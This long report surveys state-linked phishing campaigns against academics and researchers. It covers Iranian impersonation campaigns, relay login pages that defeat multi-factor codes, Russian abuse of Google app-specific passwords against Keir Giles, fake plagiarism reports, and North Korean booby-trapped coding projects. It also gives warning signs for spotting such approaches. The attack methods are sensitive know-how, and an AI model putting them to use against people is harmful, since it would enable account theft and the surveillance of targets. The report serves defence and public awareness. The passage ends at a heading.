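Proofpoint suggests that the attackers turned to ready-made remote-administration software because it was expendable, after the password theft had failed and they had begun to suspect an investigation. It could not confirm either the suspicion or the reason for choosing the software. If the attackers did suspect investigators, their behaviour late in the exchange may not be typical of how they treat real targets.

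### The same letter from two experts

On 23 June, while the first conversation was still going on, someone wrote to an apparently Israeli academic in the United States from a second Gmail account in Maloney's name, this time spelled correctly. The sender asked for help investigating the Revolutionary Guard, a subject likely to appeal to a critic of the Iranian government.

A week later the same academic received an identical text from someone posing as Patrick Clawson, a director at the Washington Institute. In early August someone again posing as Clawson asked for information and collaboration on Iran's activities in Latin America. After the first mailing to more than 20 people, the attackers wrote to only one person at a time. Proofpoint saw no emails from them between early August and its report that November.

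The campaign coincided with heightened tension between Iran and Israel (The Hacker News, 2025), but Proofpoint found no indication that it was a direct response to Israel's attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

### Three suspects and no verdict

Proofpoint compared the campaign with the activity of Charming Kitten and two other Iranian groups. TA455 usually poses as an employer and targets aerospace and defence companies. TA450, better known as MuddyWater, mainly targets governments, telecoms and transport. In the comparison below, a backdoor is malware that lets an attacker back into an infected computer.

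| | The Maloney and Clawson emails | Charming Kitten (TA453) | TA455 | MuddyWater (TA450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | Gmail, Outlook | Gmail, Outlook and other webmail | Domains the group owns | Hijacked company accounts |
| First approach | Harmless conversation | Harmless conversation | Malicious job applications | Malicious event invitations |
| Aim | Passwords and infected computers | Passwords and infected computers | Infected computers | Infected computers |
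| Domain themes | Health, recruitment, imitated organisations | Meetings, technology firms, imitated organisations | Health, aerospace, recruitment | Technology and others |
| Malicious software | Commercial remote-administration programs | Its own backdoors, occasionally | Its own backdoors | Commercial remote-administration programs and its own backdoors |

The opening emails fit Charming Kitten, but the later steps fit the other two groups better. TA455 had been registering health-themed domains since at least October 2024 and by June 2025 was often storing files on OnlyOffice. Commercial remote-administration software is common in ordinary crime but rare among state groups, and MuddyWater was the only Iranian group known to have used it. None of these clues is strong by itself, because anyone can write a polite email from Gmail, copy another group's domain names or obtain commercial software.

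Proofpoint found that one of the attackers' domains had a server set up much like those of several other domains, including a fake careers site. A link on that site led to a collection of files, which in mid-September contained recruitment documents about Boeing, a backdoor made by TA455, and an installer for the same remote-administration program that the Maloney impersonator had sent. Nobody had previously connected TA455 with that program, and Proofpoint could not explain why the files were together.

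Iran relies heavily on contractors, so people, malware and servers can pass from one group to another. Another of Proofpoint's possible explanations is cooperation between agencies. This would require the Revolutionary Guard, which is tied to Charming Kitten and TA455, to work with the Ministry of Intelligence, which is tied to MuddyWater.

Leaked paperwork makes a shared supplier more plausible. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* shows how Charming Kitten obtained a rented server. One person wrote the request, another recorded the cost in euros, and a supervisor approved it before a technician put a phishing page on the server. If the staff who buy servers don't also write to targets, two groups could receive servers from the same source without working together. The documents do not show that this happened in 2025.

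### Security analysts who did not exist

Also in mid-June 2025, days after Israel's air strikes on Iran began, computer scientists and security experts at leading Israeli universities received messages from fictitious employees of real Israeli cyber security companies. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) attributes the messages to Educated Manticore, the Israeli firm's label for activity that largely overlaps with Charming Kitten's.

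One email came from "Sarah Novominski", supposedly a threat intelligence analyst. The sender asked for "initial tips or best practices" on protecting energy infrastructure from cyberattacks, Jessica Lyons reported in The Register. During a war, a professor of computer security could easily have taken this for a genuine request.

Inventing an employee has some advantages over impersonating a real person. Kendel and Maloney had staff pages, publications and friends who knew how they wrote. An invented junior analyst has none of these, so the target finds nothing to contradict her, and the company's name makes her credible. However, the company can immediately confirm that it employs no such person.

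Another target received a WhatsApp message in which the sender claimed that cyberattacks had risen by 700 per cent since 12 June and asked for an urgent meeting about an AI-based defence. An employer's mail filter doesn't scan WhatsApp messages, so targets have to judge them without its help.

The same operation also targeted journalists. Check Point's *Educated Manticore Reemerges* describes a prominent reporter who received messages impersonating an adviser to Israel's prime minister and a former Israeli ambassador to Washington. The group had earlier posed as *The Washington Post*, *The Economist*, the Emirati *Khaleej Times* and the Azerbaijani outlet Azadliq. Antoniuk's *Israeli cyber and computer science experts phished by Iran-linked APT42* mentions a 2024 case in which the group sent malware to a prominent Jewish religious figure with a podcast invitation.

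In Check Point's view, the group entered a new phase when the war began and it started approaching computer scientists under cover of security companies. Check Point does not say what the group hoped to find in their accounts. It may have wanted unpublished research, work done for the government or industry, or the addresses of other specialists.

### A meeting page and a login for every second proof

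The first messages contained no links. The attackers replied quickly and persuasively until the target agreed to talk online. They then asked for an email address and sent a link to the meeting.

Some of these links led to a page that looked like a Google Meet invitation. The attackers had built it on Google Sites, a service that lets anyone publish a website, so its address belonged to Google. The page was little more than a picture, with versions for computers, tablets and phones. Clicking the picture opened the attackers' site and a copy of Google's login page, with the target's email address filled in.

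The login page was made for relay phishing, and it could imitate most of the ways in which Google asks for a second proof:

- a code sent by text message
- a code sent to an email address
- a code from an authenticator app
- a prompt on the target's phone, to approve with a tap

At any moment, the attackers could change what the victim saw. If the real Google asked for a text-message code, they could show a fake screen asking for one too. Check Point's list of the fake screens includes none for a security key or passkey, the two login methods that resist relay attacks.

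In 2021, Proofpoint recommended multi-factor authentication as another layer of protection against Charming Kitten. In January 2025, the group began using a tool that could get around the most common kinds. It also had similar pages for Outlook and Yahoo accounts, though Check Point rarely saw those.

The page also recorded every keystroke and sent it to the attackers immediately, so they had a professor's password even if she became suspicious and closed the window without submitting the form. Anyone who has started to fill in a suspect login page should therefore change their password.

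### What gave the false analysts away

Check Point thought the attackers had used AI to help write the Novominski email because it was formal, well structured and free of grammatical errors. But the name was "Sarah Novominski" in the text and "Sara Noviminski" on the email account, and some recipients noticed. In another campaign, the attackers also wrote a convincing message but misspelled the name on the account as "Suzzane Maloney".

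Other targets became suspicious of the link. One wanted to use a genuine Google Meet link, but the attackers insisted on their own. Another, replying in Hebrew on WhatsApp, refused to use the link because it asked for login details.

Anyone who receives such an invitation can easily test it by offering their own meeting link. An attacker who accepts a genuine link loses the chance to show a false login page, so a refusal is a better sign of an attack than how well the invitation is written. It is not proof, because some companies restrict which meeting services their staff may use.

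### An invitation to meet in Tel Aviv

The person who wrote on WhatsApp about the surge in cyberattacks also suggested meeting in person in Tel Aviv. Check Point said the proposal may have been a way to hurry the target into an online meeting, which would seem much less trouble, but it could not entirely rule out a plan that went beyond hacking.

The more serious reading has precedents. According to Lyons, Iran has sent WhatsApp messages under stolen and invented identities to draw Israeli businesspeople and academics into meetings, either to kidnap them or to gather intelligence. Neither she nor Check Point reports that anybody went to a meeting in this campaign. The first explanation is more likely, since the attackers steered people who engaged with them towards a login page. Even so, a target who receives such a proposal has good reason to tell the police or a security officer as well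 as the IT department.

### What 130 domains say about the number of targets

Check Point found that the operation used more than 130 domains on about a dozen server addresses. Sergey Shykevich, one of its researchers, told Lyons that the group used one or two domains for each person it targeted. He concluded that there were "likely dozens of intended targets" but did not know how many had lost their accounts.

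The total of 130 domains is a poor measure of how many professors the group approached in June, because the attackers had been registering domains since January, months before the war. Some of the domains ran the system behind the login pages, and the targeting of journalists also accounts for part of the total. Antoniuk reported that in the week Check Point published its findings, Palo Alto Networks said it had not yet seen a sharp increase in Iranian cyberattacks.

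The servers helped with attribution because the older ones matched those that investigators had already publicly linked to GreenCharlie, a cluster that Check Point regards as part of Educated Manticore. This is stronger evidence than a familiar email style, which a rival can copy far more easily than it can take over the servers.

Check Point also observed that the group quickly sets up domains and quickly abandons them once somebody identifies them. A university that blocks all 130 domains will stop the old links, but probably not the next campaign.

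### Officials, relatives and a roundtable on air defence

Charming Kitten has stayed active since then. In November 2025 Israel's National Digital Agency described a campaign against senior defence and government officials and attributed it with high confidence to people working for the Revolutionary Guard's intelligence organisation. The attackers invited their targets to prestigious conferences or important meetings. They sometimes also approached the targets' relatives, according to Paubox, an email security company. Relatives often have weaker protection than officials, and their messages can reveal details that make a later approach more convincing.

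Ynetnews' *New Iranian cyber campaign targets Israeli officials with deep social engineering* presents the campaign as a move away from broad, indiscriminate attacks. But the SOAS campaign four years earlier was just as selective and targeted fewer than ten organisations.

In February 2026 someone posing as Michael McManus, head of research at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, used a Hotmail account to invite a think tank researcher in the United States to a roundtable on air defence in the Middle East. The invitation went to the researcher's personal address. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the Iranian government shut down the country's internet. The correspondence still continued and spread to the work addresses of other targets, according to Proofpoint's *Iran conflict drives heightened espionage activity against Middle East targets* (2026).

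The supposed McManus sent an unrequested link to a written proposal, a harmless PDF hosted on Microsoft's real OneDrive service. A later email contained what looked like a link to a second PDF, an overview of the event, but it led to a fake OneDrive login page with the target's email address already entered. Proofpoint recorded the page on 8 March. A target who had safely opened the first document had less reason to be wary of the second link.

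By the second week of the war, this was the only campaign by a known Iranian group that Proofpoint had seen since the fighting began. The campaign had started before the war, so it shows that the group kept working on its usual targets but is weak evidence of any increase in activity. Google had reported in February that the group used Gemini models to research targets and develop personas.

TA455, one of the other two groups in the Maloney puzzle, was also active in 2026. Check Point Research (2026), which calls the group Nimbus Manticore, tracked three waves of its attacks before and during the war. The group still relied mainly on fake job offers and targeted defence, aviation and telecoms companies, so academics outside those fields are less likely to hear from it.

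Some targets face physical danger. In September 2026, British, American and Dutch agencies warned about spyware in the NCSC's *Iranian cyber targeting of dissidents, activists and journalists*. Martin (2026) reports in *Iranian cyber spies used fake MRI scan results* that Iranian state hackers spent a long time winning a victim's trust before sending a file, which in one case was a fake scan of a slipped disc. The spyware could read messages, copy contacts and switch on the microphone. Together, these capabilities can reveal where a person goes, when and with whom. The agencies said that Iran's intelligence services had in some cases plotted to kidnap or kill perceived enemies, including some abroad. An academic who works with Iranian dissidents may therefore put them at risk by losing control of an account.

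### A rare count of stolen accounts

The investigators of the SOAS, Maloney and Israeli campaigns published no totals for stolen passwords. American prosecutors have given figures for a much larger operation by the Mabna Institute, an Iranian company. Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) reproduces their August 2026 announcement of an expanded indictment.

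According to the indictment, the company targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts between about 2013 and the end of 2017, and broke into roughly 8,000 of them at 322 universities. Working for the Revolutionary Guard and other Iranian clients, it stole at least 31 terabytes of material. Two websites sold the stolen papers and access to university libraries to customers in Iran. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

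The attackers compromised about 8 per cent of the accounts they targeted, according to the prosecutors' figures. That rate comes from a mass campaign that ended years ago, so it is a poor guide to the success rate against a handful of people who each received weeks of personal attention. It shows, however, that an attacker can collect thousands of academic accounts even when more than nine in ten attempts fail.

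### Iran's denials

Iran does not appear to have responded publicly to the accusations about the SOAS scholars, the fake Maloney or the Israeli professors, but it has rejected similar ones. In February 2022, American and British agencies accused MuddyWater of attacking telecoms, defence, local government, and oil and gas organisations. Rappler (2022) reported that Iran's mission to the United Nations called the allegations "baseless" and described them as psychological warfare.

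In 2024, Iran denied an accusation by three American agencies that it had targeted that year's presidential campaigns. Iran Daily's *Iran repudiates US claims over election campaign hacking* quotes Iran's UN mission as calling the charge "unsubstantiated" and saying that Iran had neither the intention nor the motive to interfere. A Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Operated Fake Human-Resources Firm to Root Out Unfriendly Spies, Researchers Say*, identifies Charming Kitten as the group accused of hacking Donald Trump's campaign.

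Iran's denials do not address the technical evidence or the leaked office records. Governments have reached the same view as the security firms. In 2024 British and American agencies said that attackers working for the Revolutionary Guard were impersonating colleagues, well-known journalists and even relatives, according to Computer Weekly's *UK on high alert over Iranian spear phishing attacks, says NCSC*. Their targets in Britain included think tank staff, journalists, activists, and current and former officials. The evidence that Charming Kitten works for the Guard is therefore much stronger than the denials suggest, although nobody has shown which Iranian group wrote as Maloney and Clawson.

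## Specialists on Russia targeted in 2025

In May 2025, hackers wrote to Keir Giles, a British specialist on the Russian military and Russian information operations and a senior consulting fellow at Chatham House, a London think tank. Unlike the Iranian groups, they used no fake login pages or malicious files. Giles used only Google's real website, yet he lost control of several email accounts.

### An invitation from "Claudie S. Weber"

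The first email arrived on 22 May. The sender posed as a State Department official called Claudie S. Weber and invited Giles to a "private online conversation" with her colleagues, the kind of consultation he is often asked to join. After Giles asked for help, Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak investigated the case at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They found no evidence that such an official exists (*Same Sea, New Phish*, 2025).

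The sender used a Gmail account but copied four state.gov addresses, including one in Weber's name. A recipient might assume that one of these officials would speak up if something was wrong. Emails to the addresses did not bounce, because the State Department's server apparently accepts mail sent to nonexistent addresses. Citizen Lab believes the attackers knew this. The invitation also arrived during Washington working hours. Its English was fluent but a little generic, so the attackers may have used a language model.

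Giles replied that he was interested but might not be free on the proposed date. The next day the supposed Weber invited him to register for the department's "MS DoS Guest Tenant" platform. The attackers did not press him about the date but suggested setting up the platform for future use. They then sent a PDF of instructions with official-looking markings and a revision history.

To follow the instructions, Giles had to go to Google's real account settings, create an app-specific password named "ms.state.gov", and send it to the official who had issued the invitation. Google accepts any text as the name, which only Giles could see, but "ms.state.gov" made it look as if he was connecting to a government system.

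Giles first completed the steps with an account that was apparently not the one the attackers wanted, so they steered him towards others. When he had trouble creating the passwords, the person posing as Weber said she had consulted her IT team and asked him for screenshots of two settings pages from both his work and personal accounts. After at least ten exchanges, Giles had given the attackers passwords to several accounts.

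### Why the second proof did not help

Some older mail programs cannot ask for a one-time code, so Google generates a random 16-character password that lets them into the account without a second proof of identity. The attackers entered Giles's 16-character passwords into their own mail program, which let them avoid the ordinary login page that MFA still protected.

Unlike relay phishing, this method doesn't require attackers to catch a code within seconds, because an app-specific password works until someone revokes it. It also doesn't require a fake website, so a target who checks the web address will find that it really is Google's.

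Roncone and Shields say that Google notifies users when they create one of these passwords. The notice can alert someone whose account an intruder has already entered, but Giles created the passwords himself, believing he had a good reason to. He complained to CyberScoop that Google had not alerted him to the risks (*Unusually patient suspected Russian hackers pose as State Department*). Citizen Lab recommends putting a warning about such attacks on the page where users create the passwords.

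Giles compared the feature to investing in locks for the front door but "leaving the window open", according to The Record's *Takeover of British Russia expert’s email accounts used novel phishing tactic*. A Google spokesperson replied that there was "no vulnerability" and that other services also offer such passwords. Nobody broke Google's software, but Giles's complaint is fair because the feature is a deliberate exception to MFA. Google had been phasing out these passwords in Workspace, its service for organisations, under a plan announced in 2019. Google's Advanced Protection Program blocks them.

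### How the intrusion came to light

Google detected the attack, locked the affected accounts and disabled the attackers' Gmail account. After Giles recovered his accounts, he found a notice in their activity logs of a suspicious login attempt on 4 June, 13 days after the first email. None of the investigators has said how much mail the attackers copied.

In mid-June Giles warned his contacts on LinkedIn to be careful with any unexpected email from him. He also told them that messages they had sent him might appear in a future leak, according to The Record's *Hackers impersonating US government compromise email account of prominent Russia researcher*. Even after Giles had gone public, the supposed State Department official kept writing to him about technical difficulties and asking him to be patient.

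Google found a second campaign, in which the suggested name for the password had a Ukrainian and Microsoft theme. It linked this campaign to the one against Giles because the attackers used the same residential proxy, a service that makes a login appear to come from an ordinary home. From at least April to early June 2025, the group wrote to prominent academics and critics of Russia. Google gave no precise number, but Shields told CyberScoop that the attacks were not "widespread", because the method takes so much time.

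### Why an expert on deception fell for it

Hackers had targeted Giles before, and he told Reuters reporters Satter and Pearson that he is usually wary of unsolicited pitches. He had escaped an attempt by a different Russian group little more than a year earlier, partly by luck. He did not open that group's email until much later in the day, when he was in no hurry, and he noticed that the address was unusual and that the supposed colleague would not normally send a password-protected PDF.

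In 2025 Giles had plenty of time to think, but he was still deceived. He told CyberScoop that something had always seemed off in earlier attempts, but this time he could not find anywhere the attackers had "put a foot wrong". He told Citizen Lab that the content, the timing and the government addresses were "pillars of plausibility". John Scott-Railton told CyberScoop that it was as if the attackers knew what people had learned to expect from Russian hackers "and then did the opposite". Giles's experience may therefore have made him more vulnerable, because someone who has learned to look for haste and bad grammar may relax when both are missing.

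The order of the requests probably mattered too. Giles had agreed to a meeting before anyone mentioned a password, and by then the registration looked like a tedious formality. When it went wrong, the attackers gave him a technical problem to solve, which drew his attention away from who Weber was.

There were warning signs, although Giles told Reuters that he saw no red flag "even in retrospect". It is odd for a State Department official with a government address to write from Gmail, and American and South Korean agencies had listed official messages from webmail accounts as a warning sign in 2023. A phone call to the department might also have exposed the persona. The clearest sign was the request for an app-specific password, which no outside organisation needs to let a guest into a meeting. But only someone who knew what such a password does would have recognised the danger, and Citizen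 Lab had never seen this kind of attack before.

Giles was open about his mistake because other victims' silence had, he said, limited what anyone could do about an earlier round of attacks. Hackers had used those victims' accounts to target him, and the victims were too embarrassed to discuss it.

### From low to moderate confidence

Google named the group UNC6293 and in June 2025 linked it, with low confidence, to APT29, which belongs to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). Gabby Roncone told CyberScoop that APT29 normally targets diplomatic bodies and other large organisations, whereas this group was patiently targeting individuals. The Russian Foreign Ministry did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

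By August 2026 Google had raised its confidence in the link to moderate, according to *Google flags Russian spies abusing real login features* (Lagonsin, 2026). It also had high confidence that the group was connected to Russia, based on its targets, themes and methods. The SVR is therefore a more plausible culprit than when the Giles case became public, though Google is still not certain.

After its campaign was publicized, the group opened new accounts in late June 2025 with usernames similar to the disabled ones. Still posing as the State Department, it wrote again to people who had answered the first time. Paganini (2026) notes in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp* that in October the group was reusing screenshots from its June instructions, including the "ms.state.gov" label, with new text around them. The group usually approached fewer than five people at a time.

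The Hacker News' *Suspected Russian Hackers Abuse Google OAuth and WhatsApp Linking to Hijack Accounts* (2026) describes another method the group had added by June 2026. The target logs in to a genuine service, then sends the supposed official a verification code or the full web address from the browser, either of which lets the attackers into the account. As in the Giles case, the login page is real, and the victim loses the account by sending the attackers information afterwards.

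Google also linked a second group, UNC7005, to APT29 with moderate confidence. In May 2026 this group copied an invitation to GLOBSEC, a real security forum, and asked recipients to choose a wine for a dinner that did not exist. It was less careful than the group that deceived Giles. Its registration form included the phrase "Embassy security policy", left over from an earlier lure.

### Star Blizzard and the colleague's draft

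Two security companies attributed the earlier attempt on Giles to Star Blizzard, a group that Britain and its allies link to the FSB. It often poses as a colleague who wants comments on a draft. Around the start of 2024, it asked researchers to read an op-ed about sanctions on Moscow and a draft of Ukraine's maritime security strategy, according to The Record's *Russian spies impersonating Western researchers in ongoing hacking campaign*.

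The attackers had prepared real articles to support the story, and at least one victim sent feedback. Another person, whom the group had probably hacked, stopped speaking to colleagues after learning that the article was a lure.

One persona used a Proton Mail address in the same format as the impersonated researcher's real Gmail address, along with the same profile picture. Another address replaced a lowercase L with a capital i, which looks almost identical in many typefaces.

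Citizen Lab found that Star Blizzard often left the attachment out of its first email on purpose. The omission looked like an ordinary mistake and gave interested recipients a reason to write back and ask for the file. The PDF that followed showed blurred text and a link that supposedly decrypted it but led to a relay phishing page.

The group's targets included Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, whom it approached by posing as another former ambassador he knew. In 2022 it also appeared to expand its targeting to defence companies and US Department of Energy facilities, according to CISA's *Russian FSB Cyber Actor Star Blizzard Continues Worldwide Spearphishing Campaigns*, the American edition of the December 2023 advisory.

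Other FSB hackers use similar personas. In November 2026 the investigative journalist Christo Grozev received a Signal message from someone posing as a German journalist he had not been in touch with for several years. Grozev noticed Russian turns of phrase in the English, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists* (2026). European security sources attributed the wider campaign to a group other than Star Blizzard. American authorities place that group in the FSB's Border Service.

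### What happened to the stolen correspondence

Star Blizzard has leaked some of the material it has stolen. The UK government's *UK exposes attempted Russian cyber interference in politics and democratic processes* blames the group for hacking the Institute for Statecraft, a British think tank that worked against disinformation, in 2018. From December 2021, the group also had access to an account of the institute's founder, Christopher Donnelly. Documents from both intrusions later became public. The institute closed after Russian and then British outlets published its internal emails.

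The British government also holds the group responsible for stealing US-UK trade talks papers that leaked before the 2019 general election. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, displayed them during the campaign. In another case, private correspondence between Richard Dearlove, a former head of the intelligence service MI6, and his associates appeared online as part of a disinformation story.

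In December 2023 Britain and the United States sanctioned an FSB officer and another member of Star Blizzard. British ministers said that the group's attempts to interfere in politics had failed. Giles called this claim misleading. He regards the end of the Institute for Statecraft as a great success for Moscow, and argues that nobody can know how many people voted differently because of the trade papers. He has the better argument about the institute, but the lack of evidence about the election supports neither side.

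Giles expects his own stolen mail to be published in a similar way, with altered or invented messages mixed in. He calls this method "hack-forge-dump". The genuine messages make the false ones easier to believe. Citizen Lab also thinks such a release is likely. The British leaks are an imperfect precedent, however, because they came from an FSB group, while Google links the people who deceived Giles to the SVR.

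A leak can embarrass researchers abroad, but their contacts in Russia may face prison or physical harm if the FSB reads their messages. Citizen Lab thinks Star Blizzard may choose some targets because they have many contacts in Russia.

### False plagiarism reports inside Russia

In October 2025, a sender posing as eLibrary, a Russian online library of scientific literature, emailed political scientists, economists and specialists in international relations at major Russian universities and research institutes. The emails offered each scholar a plagiarism report to download. *Operation ForumTroll continues*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, attributes the emails to a group the company calls ForumTroll.

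The people who deceived Giles spent nearly two weeks winning his trust, but ForumTroll put the link in its email and relied on alarming the recipient. A Kaspersky researcher pointed out in the company's announcement that a scholar who fears an accusation of plagiarism may click quickly, and added that academics are easy to reach because their profiles often list contact details (Kaspersky, 2025).

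The group had prepared for months. It registered a lookalike domain in March 2025, probably so that spam filters would no longer treat it as new by the time it sent the emails. It put a copy of eLibrary's homepage there, which contained traces of a visit to the real site in December 2024.

The link led to an archive named with the scholar's surname, first name and patronymic. It held about 100 ordinary images and a shortcut file that installed malware when the scholar opened it. A blurred report from a Russian plagiarism checker then appeared, so the scholar saw roughly what the email had promised. Meanwhile, the attackers gained remote access to the computer through Tuoni, a commercial tool that companies use to test their security. Each download link apparently worked only once, which made the attack harder to investigate.

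Kaspersky connected the emails to attacks on Russian organisations that spring, because both used the same program to load the malware and the same technique to keep it running after a restart. In the spring attacks, which were more advanced, the group exploited previously unknown software flaws, including one in Chrome, and used Dante, spyware made by the Italian company Memento Labs. The October attack worked only if the scholar clicked the link, downloaded the archive and opened the shortcut.

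The evidence that one group ran both campaigns is fairly good, but nobody has publicly established who the group works for. Kaspersky says the group has targeted people and organisations in Russia and Belarus since at least 2022, but names no government. OffSeq's *New ForumTroll Phishing Attacks Target Russian Scholars Using Fake eLibrary Emails* describes the group's origins as unknown. A foreign intelligence service trying to understand Russian policy might target these scholars, but so might a domestic service watching its own academics. The use of commercial spyware suggests a customer with money but does not identify that customer. Kaspersky has not published how many scholars received the emails or opened the file.

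## Requests for software and offers of joint code

The hackers who deceived Keir Giles wanted his passwords to get into his email. Someone who wants a particular program can ask a person who has it for a copy. American prosecutors accuse Song Wu, a Chinese aerospace engineer, of making such requests for five years while posing as American researchers and engineers. A North Korean group instead offered code to security researchers, and the code infected the computers of those who used it.

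### The charges against Song Wu

The US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced the case in September 2024 in *Chinese National Charged for Multi-Year “Spear-Phishing” Campaign*. Song, then 39, faces 14 counts of wire fraud (fraud committed through electronic communications) and 14 counts of aggravated identity theft. Each fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison. A conviction for identity theft would add a mandatory two years to any other sentence.

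Prosecutors allege that Song opened email accounts in the names of US-based researchers and engineers and used them from around January 2017 to December 2021 to ask for software and source code. The recipients worked for NASA, the Air Force, the Navy, the Army and the Federal Aviation Administration, for aerospace companies, and for major research universities in Georgia, Michigan, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Indiana and Ohio.

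He allegedly wanted software for aerospace engineering and computational fluid dynamics, which simulates how air and other fluids flow around an object. Love (2024), in *Multi-year spear-phishing campaign finally caught*, names two NASA tools among them: CBAero, which predicts the aerodynamics of a design, and DAC, which NASA reserves for US government use. Such software has industrial uses but can also help engineers develop tactical missiles.

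During those years Song worked as an engineer for the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned company in Beijing that makes civilian and military aircraft. AVIC claims more than 400,000 employees, according to The Hacker News (2024). In 2020 and 2021, the United States barred Americans from investing in the company and some of its subsidiaries.

His employer makes a state purpose plausible, but the prosecutors did not say in their announcement that AVIC or the Chinese government ordered the emails. He is charged with fraud and identity theft, not espionage. UT Austin went further, telling its researchers that the people who answered "were writing to a spy".

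### The favour that Stephen had not done

*Chinese national accused by Feds of spear-phishing for NASA, military source code* (Lyons, 2024) quotes one of the emails from the indictment. On 28 April 2020, the sender asked the recipient for a copy of NASCART-GT, a program that NASA projects appear to use. He said he had already asked Stephen for the code but had heard nothing, and suggested that Stephen "must be too busy."

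UT Austin describes the emails as polished, but this one is short and contains a grammatical mistake. It is persuasive because it mentions Stephen, presumably someone the recipient knew, which implies that the sender already belongs to the group that shares the program. The mention also makes the request look like a small favour for a busy colleague, so the recipient has less reason to ask whether the sender is allowed to have the code. The recipient could have checked the story by asking Stephen.

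### How many people sent the software

Nobody has published the number of recipients who sent software. NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, writes in *NASA Investigators Expose a Chinese National Phishing for Defense Software* that Song targeted dozens of professors, researchers and engineers, and that the scheme worked "in some instances". The indictment contains the same phrase and, as Lyons points out, does not detail which programs the victims sent. UT Austin states that many recipients replied without hesitation, but no count has been published, and those who replied did not necessarily send software.

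According to the OIG, the victims who sent software also unknowingly broke US export rules, which restrict the transfer of certain equipment, software and technology to other countries. Neither the OIG nor the prosecutors mention any penalty for a victim. Even so, a researcher who discovers that she has sent controlled code abroad may hesitate to report it, especially if she fears for her job.

The case began when someone told the OIG's cyber crime investigators about a Gmail account in the name of an established aerospace professor who often worked with NASA. An impersonator was using it to ask the professor's colleagues for export-controlled software. Investigators then found that the same person had approached many others. The OIG does not identify who reported the account, but any of the colleagues could have exposed it by mentioning the request to the real professor.

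The OIG identifies two warning signs in Song's emails. He asked for the same software several times, and he did not explain why he needed it. The missing explanation is the more useful sign because a single recipient can notice it and ask for one. Repeated requests are harder to spot if they go to different people, who may never compare their emails.

The OIG also warns of odd wire transfers, sudden changes in payment terms and unusual delivery methods. These signs could help identify a fraudulent equipment buyer, but they would not have helped anyone who received the email about NASCART-GT, which offered no money. The OIG has opened more than 80 cases of suspected export-control violations in the past decade, but it does not say how many involved impersonation.

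Song is wanted on a federal arrest warrant and was still at large when The Hacker News (2026) reported on the OIG's account in April 2026. The OIG presents its account as established fact and refers to co-conspirators it has not identified. No court has yet tested the evidence, and Song is presumed innocent.

### A research blog with real guest authors

Security researchers look for flaws in software, often so that its maker can fix them. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A government hacking group that steals an unpublished exploit can use it against anyone who runs the software. CISA (2021) reported that a group posing as researchers was trying to steal exploits and zero-days, among other things.

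Microsoft attributed those personas with high confidence to a North Korean state-sponsored group it now calls Diamond Sleet, which it tracks separately from Kimsuky. It based this judgement on the group's methods, servers, malware and accounts. Google also blamed a North Korean government-backed group.

The group began building a reputation on Twitter in mid-2020 by sharing other people's good security material and linking to its own research blog. By Microsoft's count, its accounts had roughly 2,000 followers, including many prominent researchers, and a post usually attracted several hundred likes or retweets. Some of those retweets came from the group's other accounts.

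Weidemann (2021), a member of the Google team that tracks government-backed hackers, reports in *New campaign targeting security researchers* that the blog analysed publicly known vulnerabilities and carried guest posts by genuine researchers who did not know who ran it. A cautious visitor who looked up the vulnerabilities or the guest authors would therefore have found that they were real.

On 14 January 2021 the group posted a video that supposedly showed a working exploit for a recently fixed flaw in Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Viewers pointed out in the comments that the demonstration was fake. The group then used a second Twitter account to insist that it was "not a fake video". The viewers had the expertise to judge the exploit, but they could not tell from the faked result whether it came from an amateur seeking attention or a foreign intelligence service.

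### The project that infected its reader

The personas began conversations by asking security questions or discussing exploit techniques. If a researcher responded, the personas suggested moving to email or a chat service such as Discord. They then asked whether the researcher would like to work on a vulnerability together, and sent a project for Visual Studio, a Microsoft program for writing software.

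Such a project contains source code and instructions for turning it into a working program, which programmers call building. The instructions can include commands that run automatically during the build, and programmers normally use these for chores such as copying files. The group used one to launch malware:

1. The researcher opened the project and found code for exploiting a vulnerability, as the persona had promised.
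2. To test the code, the researcher built the project.
3. Visual Studio carried out the build instructions, including a command that started a malicious program disguised as a database file.
4. The malware arranged to start again whenever the user logged in, and contacted the attackers' server.

Researchers routinely build their colleagues' code. A researcher who read the source code first would still have missed the danger unless she also inspected the build instructions.

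The malware then contacted the server every 60 seconds. Microsoft saw the operators listing all the files on a victim's disk, taking screenshots and installing further programs. They also had a tool for stealing passwords saved in Chrome. Microsoft advised victims to assume that the attackers had full control of the computer and to rebuild it.

Alejandro Caceres, who owned the security firm Hyperion Gray, received one of these projects. He opened it only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, so it did no real harm. The Stack reports that he was frustrated because the sender was "someone vetted by a friend", and that he offered $20,000 to anyone who could identify the person. The friend may have relied on the same Twitter accounts and blog that everyone else could see.

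Caceres began retaliating in January 2022 with an attack that took every publicly visible North Korean website offline intermittently, and eventually for more than a week, according to *A Vigilante Hacker Took Down North Korea’s Internet*, a WIRED article reposted by HITB.

### Infected without a conversation

The group also infected the computers of researchers it had never contacted or sent a file. On 14 October 2020 it shared a link to a new post on its blog about a way to exploit Chrome. Between 19 and 21 October several researchers followed the link in Chrome and soon had the group's malware on their computers.

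Some victims were running fully updated versions of Windows 10 and Chrome. Both companies suspected that the blog had exploited Chrome, possibly through a zero-day, but neither could prove it. Microsoft did not think every visitor had been infected, even on those dates.

The attackers' months of work on their reputation also helped them here, because other members of the security community had shared links to the blog. A reader might follow a colleague's link without ever seeing one of the group's accounts, and advice to be wary of strangers who offer to collaborate would have been no use to that reader.

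Microsoft discovered the campaign when its security software caught the malware trying to gain greater control of a computer. In another case the attackers tried to exploit an old component of an antivirus product, but their code was faulty and crashed the victim's machine. Microsoft warned that security staff can easily dismiss the early signs of such an attack as minor alerts.

### New personas in 2021 and 2023

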